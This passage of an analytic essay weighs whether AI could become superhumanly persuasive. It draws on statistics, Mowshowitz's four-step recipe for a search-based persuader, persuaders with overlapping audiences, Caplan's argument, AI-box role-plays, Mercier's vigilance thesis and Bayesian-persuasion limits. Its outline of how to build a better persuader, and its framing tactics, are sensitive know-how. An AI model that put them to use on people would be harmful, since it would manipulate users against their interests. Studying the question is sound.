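The result also depends on the shape of the curve. A log-normal curve has a longer upper tail. With the same average and spread as the selected laypeople, it puts the best of a million at about 29 points instead of 17.6. A sample of 87 laypeople is too small to show which curve is accurate for a one-in-a-million person.

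No version of this calculation gives a ceiling, because a normal curve has no upper end. The expected best keeps rising as the population grows, although going from a million people to a billion adds less than 3 points even with the larger spread. The calculation also applies only to humans who type for about a quarter of an hour. AI systems aren't drawn from the human population, so we can't use the human curve to estimate how persuasive one could become.

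### Imitation, search and combined strengths

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it absurd that anyone thinks humans are close to the limit. His argument describes how someone could build a better persuader:

1. Start with a system that imitates the best human persuaders.
2. Have it notice every signal in the listener's replies, with unlimited time to think and no emotional mistakes.
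3. Before each message, have it write many possible replies and simulate how this listener would respond to each, several turns ahead.
4. Send the reply that leads to the best simulated outcome.

The third step resembles the search that helped computers beat the best human players of Go. The British experiments used a simpler version, in which a reward model chose among a dozen replies without looking further ahead. This added little for models that developers had already trained well.

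How much a larger search would add depends mainly on the quality of the simulation. Suppose the true effects of possible replies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the simulator's predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with those true effects. If both follow bell curves, choosing the reply with the highest prediction out of $n$ gives an expected gain of

$$G = \rho \sigma m_n$$

A persuader who could perfectly predict how listeners respond would gain 1.63σ by choosing from 12 replies. That is more than the 1.46σ gained by choosing from a million replies when predicted and actual effects have a correlation of 0.3.

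Predicting several turns ahead adds further errors. If a simulator predicts the general direction of a listener's reply 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict five replies in a row only about 33% of the time. A Go program has the exact rules and can replay a position repeatedly, but nobody can return a listener to the start of a conversation.

Mowshowitz could reply that simulators will improve. The researchers trained their reward model on about 56,000 conversations, while a large chatbot company may have billions. Most of the company's conversations don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so they are much less useful than their number suggests. But a company that sells products or collects donations through a chatbot would have a clear record of which conversations succeeded, and could train on it.

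Search would help most if good arguments are hard to find but easy to accept. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats persuasion as the computational problem of finding a way to frame facts everybody knows so that the listener reaches the conclusion the persuader wants. If finding such a frame is like solving a crossword clue, where the answer is hard to find but seems obvious once somebody says it, a fast machine would find frames that human persuaders had missed. But if no frame would persuade a particular listener, searching for longer can't produce one.

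Alexander adds that even if AI never exceeded the best human at any single skill, it could combine the skills of many people, such as Clinton's charm and Bismarck's statecraft. Other believers point out that although every great persuader fails with most people, most listeners may be susceptible to at least one of them. An AI that could imitate them all and choose the right one for each listener might succeed with nearly everyone.

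If an AI combined the abilities of several persuaders, the share of people it could win over would depend on how much the groups they each persuade overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 10% of the public. If each wins over different people, the AI could win over everyone. If their successes are independent, it could win over about 65%, because about 35% of people would resist all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). If all ten win over the same people, it could win over only 10%.

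The evidence so far suggests a large overlap in the people different persuaders can persuade. Personalization added less than half a point in the British experiments, and Coppock found that different people respond to the same information in similar ways. In the 2026 trials, human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, nobody has tested many different persuaders on the same people, or on a choice as personal as joining a movement.

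Some strengths are also hard to copy. People listened to Steve Jobs partly because of the products he had already made, and a singer's fans care about her opinion because it is hers. An AI could write in either person's style, but it could use their reputation only by pretending to be them. Alexander imagines the AI as an extremely attractive face on a video call, which also goes beyond text.

### Ten words and a narrow channel

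The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. He can't have tested every possibility, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about $10^{43}$ strings of ten. He relies instead on the view that words act through what a reader understands, believes and wants.

That view is reasonable, and Caplan is almost certainly right about himself. Ten words can have a large effect when they bring news. A mother who reads that her child is in hospital will leave work immediately, however badly the message is written. She goes because she already wants to be with her child and now knows where he is. The words Caplan has in mind would have to overturn one of his strongest wishes without giving him any such news.

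But Caplan's example combines a very short message, one particular person and one of the most extreme acts possible. Believers in superpersuasion can accept it and still expect AI to achieve far more with ten thousand words, a less extreme request or a free choice of targets. The chat logs of people with delusions include those of a user who died by suicide during a long exchange with a chatbot, although we can't determine from the logs what the chatbot caused. Caplan's remark is a good argument against level 5 but provides little evidence about level 3.

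A more general argument for a low maximum is that text gives an AI limited means of influence, and intelligence can't always make up for that. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that can send only a few hundred words may be unable to achieve much, however intelligent it is.

The best evidence for this is the second debater experiment, in which AI lost its lead and only tied once it had to write short, slow messages. A model prepared for such messages might have kept part of that lead.

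Text is much less restrictive over a longer period. Someone who reads a chatbot's messages for 15 minutes a day, at 240 words a minute, reads about 1.3 million words in a year, more than twice the length of *War and Peace*. The user would also reveal a great deal about herself in her messages. The argument from narrowness supports a low maximum for a brief exchange, but not for a year of daily contact.

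Adversarial examples are inputs that look harmless but make an AI system produce an output the attacker has chosen. Some people think they show that exactly the right short text could control a person. Attackers who know a system's internal values can calculate these inputs, or try millions of variations on a copy. Nobody has a copy of a human brain to test messages on, and a person who receives a series of strange messages will become suspicious. If people have similar weaknesses, a persuader would have to find them in very few attempts and without access to the brain's internal workings.

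In "AI box" role-plays, one player acted as a captive AI and tried to persuade another player, by text, to release it. The outcomes were mixed and the players didn't publish the transcripts, so these games are very weak evidence for either side.

### Vigilance and adaptation

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low ceiling. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If our ancestors had believed whatever others told them, speakers would have exploited them, and listeners would have done better to ignore speech. Humans still listen to each other, so listening must have benefited them on average. Mercier concludes that we evolved to compare what we hear with what we already believe, judge the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares our interests.

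Mercier also argues that many strange and false beliefs do people no harm, because they rarely act on them. People check claims more carefully when a mistake would hurt them. This fits the small effects of late campaign advertising and the Unification Church's failure to keep more than a few of its workshop guests. It also suggests that moving a slider in a survey, which has no consequences, is a poor guide to whether someone would give up their savings.

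The 2026 trials show that this vigilance can fail badly against false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Most had little reason to check anything and might be more careful before a high-stakes decision, but they did not notice the falsehoods just by reading.

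Our ancestors mostly judged people they knew, whose past behaviour they could remember and who would suffer if others caught them lying. Readers of a chatbot have little of this information. Fluency and detail are also weaker signs of effort and competence when a model can produce them in seconds. A trait that protected people in small groups can work poorly in a new environment, just as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Mercier's argument therefore makes it unlikely that most people will believe whatever they are told, but we can't infer from it how persuasive a new kind of speaker could be.

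People can also learn to resist a method after seeing it used. The quiz takers who lost trust in Claude did so within ten questions, and in another experiment a brief warning helped protect people against political persuasion by a chatbot. Societies have adapted to telephone sales and junk email through habits, filters and laws, and sceptics expect them to adapt to persuasive AI too.

Not every defence works. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Adaptation also requires people to notice what is happening. Outsiders can't see a private conversation and complain about it as they could about a misleading poster, and a persuader who can test new approaches every day may change them faster than the public learns. Even a society that adapts well may do so only after the first large success. Adaptation is a reason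 to expect a method's effect to shrink over the years, but it is much weaker evidence about how large the effect could be at first.

### The limit for a rational listener

Economic theory does provide a true maximum for listeners who reason perfectly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

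Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
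| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's decision | Convicts 60 | Acquits 40 |

Of the 60 defendants whose results point to guilt, half are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60%.

No investigation could get more than 60%. A judge who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, can become more or less sure in particular cases, but her average belief after hearing the evidence must equal her belief beforehand. If $p$ is her initial belief, $t$ is how sure she must be to convict, and $q$ is the share of defendants she convicts, then those convictions alone contribute at least $q \times t$ to her average belief. This can't exceed $p$, so

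$$q \leq \frac{p}{t} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The limit is much lower for an act that requires high confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks that one in 100 callers who ask for a password is entitled to it, and she gives it out only if she is at least 95% sure. If she reasons perfectly, no method of persuasion could make her give it to more than 0.01/0.95 of callers, or about 1.05%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the limit also holds if the persuader can hide results or lie, because a perfectly rational listener allows for that possibility.

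Real listeners don't meet the conditions for this limit, which requires the engineer to know how easily an impostor could produce the evidence she hears. Suppose a caller mentions private details that every genuine caller would know, and she believes only one impostor in 1,900 could find them. The details then make her 95% sure that the caller is genuine. If AI now lets every impostor find those details and she doesn't know it, she will give the password to every caller who asks, instead of about 1% of them. Once she learns what AI can do, the details will no longer convince her.

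The conspiracy experiments suggest that such mistakes are common. A rational listener who understood how a persuader chose his claims would not, on average, become more confident of something false. Yet people's confidence in conspiracy theories rose by 12 to 23 points on average after models that were allowed to lie argued for them. Some of those theories may have been partly true, but surely too few to explain the increase.

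The limit also holds only if the persuader and listener start from the same belief. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies what happens when their starting beliefs differ. Suppose the judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the true share is 60%. Out of 100 defendants, the same investigation would then point to guilt for all 60 who are guilty and about 17 of the 40 who are innocent, so she would convict about 77%. A difference in starting beliefs could also help explain why accurate evidence persuaded so many believers in conspiracy theories. They started far from the truth, so the evidence went against them more often than they would have expected.

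The 60% limit also assumes that the judge follows Bayes's rule. Suppose she overreacts to evidence, so that a result 1.5 times as likely under guilt as under innocence affects her as if it were 2.25 times as likely. The prosecutor could then use a less accurate test that points to guilt for 65% of innocent defendants, and she would convict 76% of all defendants. A judge who underreacted would convict fewer than 60%. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that in several settings a persuader can also gain by giving biased listeners information in stages, which never helps with listeners who follow Bayes's rule. A long conversation might therefore influence biased listeners more than any single message could.

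Persuaders can mislead people without giving them any new facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer a new explanation of facts the listener already knows. For example, an entrepreneur's first two companies might have failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success is the same every time, but starts with no idea what it is, should put the next company's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she believes him, she should put the chance at 80%.

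In this example the entrepreneur is wrong, because the chance stayed the same, but his story fits the record better. The record would have a probability of 8.3% if his story were true, compared with only 1.7% under the truth. An investor who prefers whichever explanation fits best will therefore believe him, even if somebody else has told her the truth. This is especially likely when the facts are largely random, because a persuader who already knows the results can invent a pattern to match them.

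The need to fit the facts still limits such stories. If the listener accepts only explanations that fit at least as well as her own, it follows from Bayes's rule that her final belief in a claim can't exceed

$$\frac{\text{her initial belief in the claim}}{\text{the probability of the facts under her own explanation}}$$

Suppose someone gives a claim one chance in 1,000, and the known facts had a 10% probability under her own explanation. No new story about those facts can make her more than 1% sure of the claim. If that probability was only 0.1%, the formula sets no limit. A persuader who wants to change her mind completely should therefore talk about events she finds very hard to explain.

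Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show how competition can protect the listener. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can each offer a juror any interpretation of ambiguous evidence, the juror reaches the same verdict as she would have without that evidence, because each lawyer can offer a story that fits what the juror already believed. A persuader does better if he has no rival, or if he can send each listener a different private message. A chatbot that talks to people one at a time often has both advantages.
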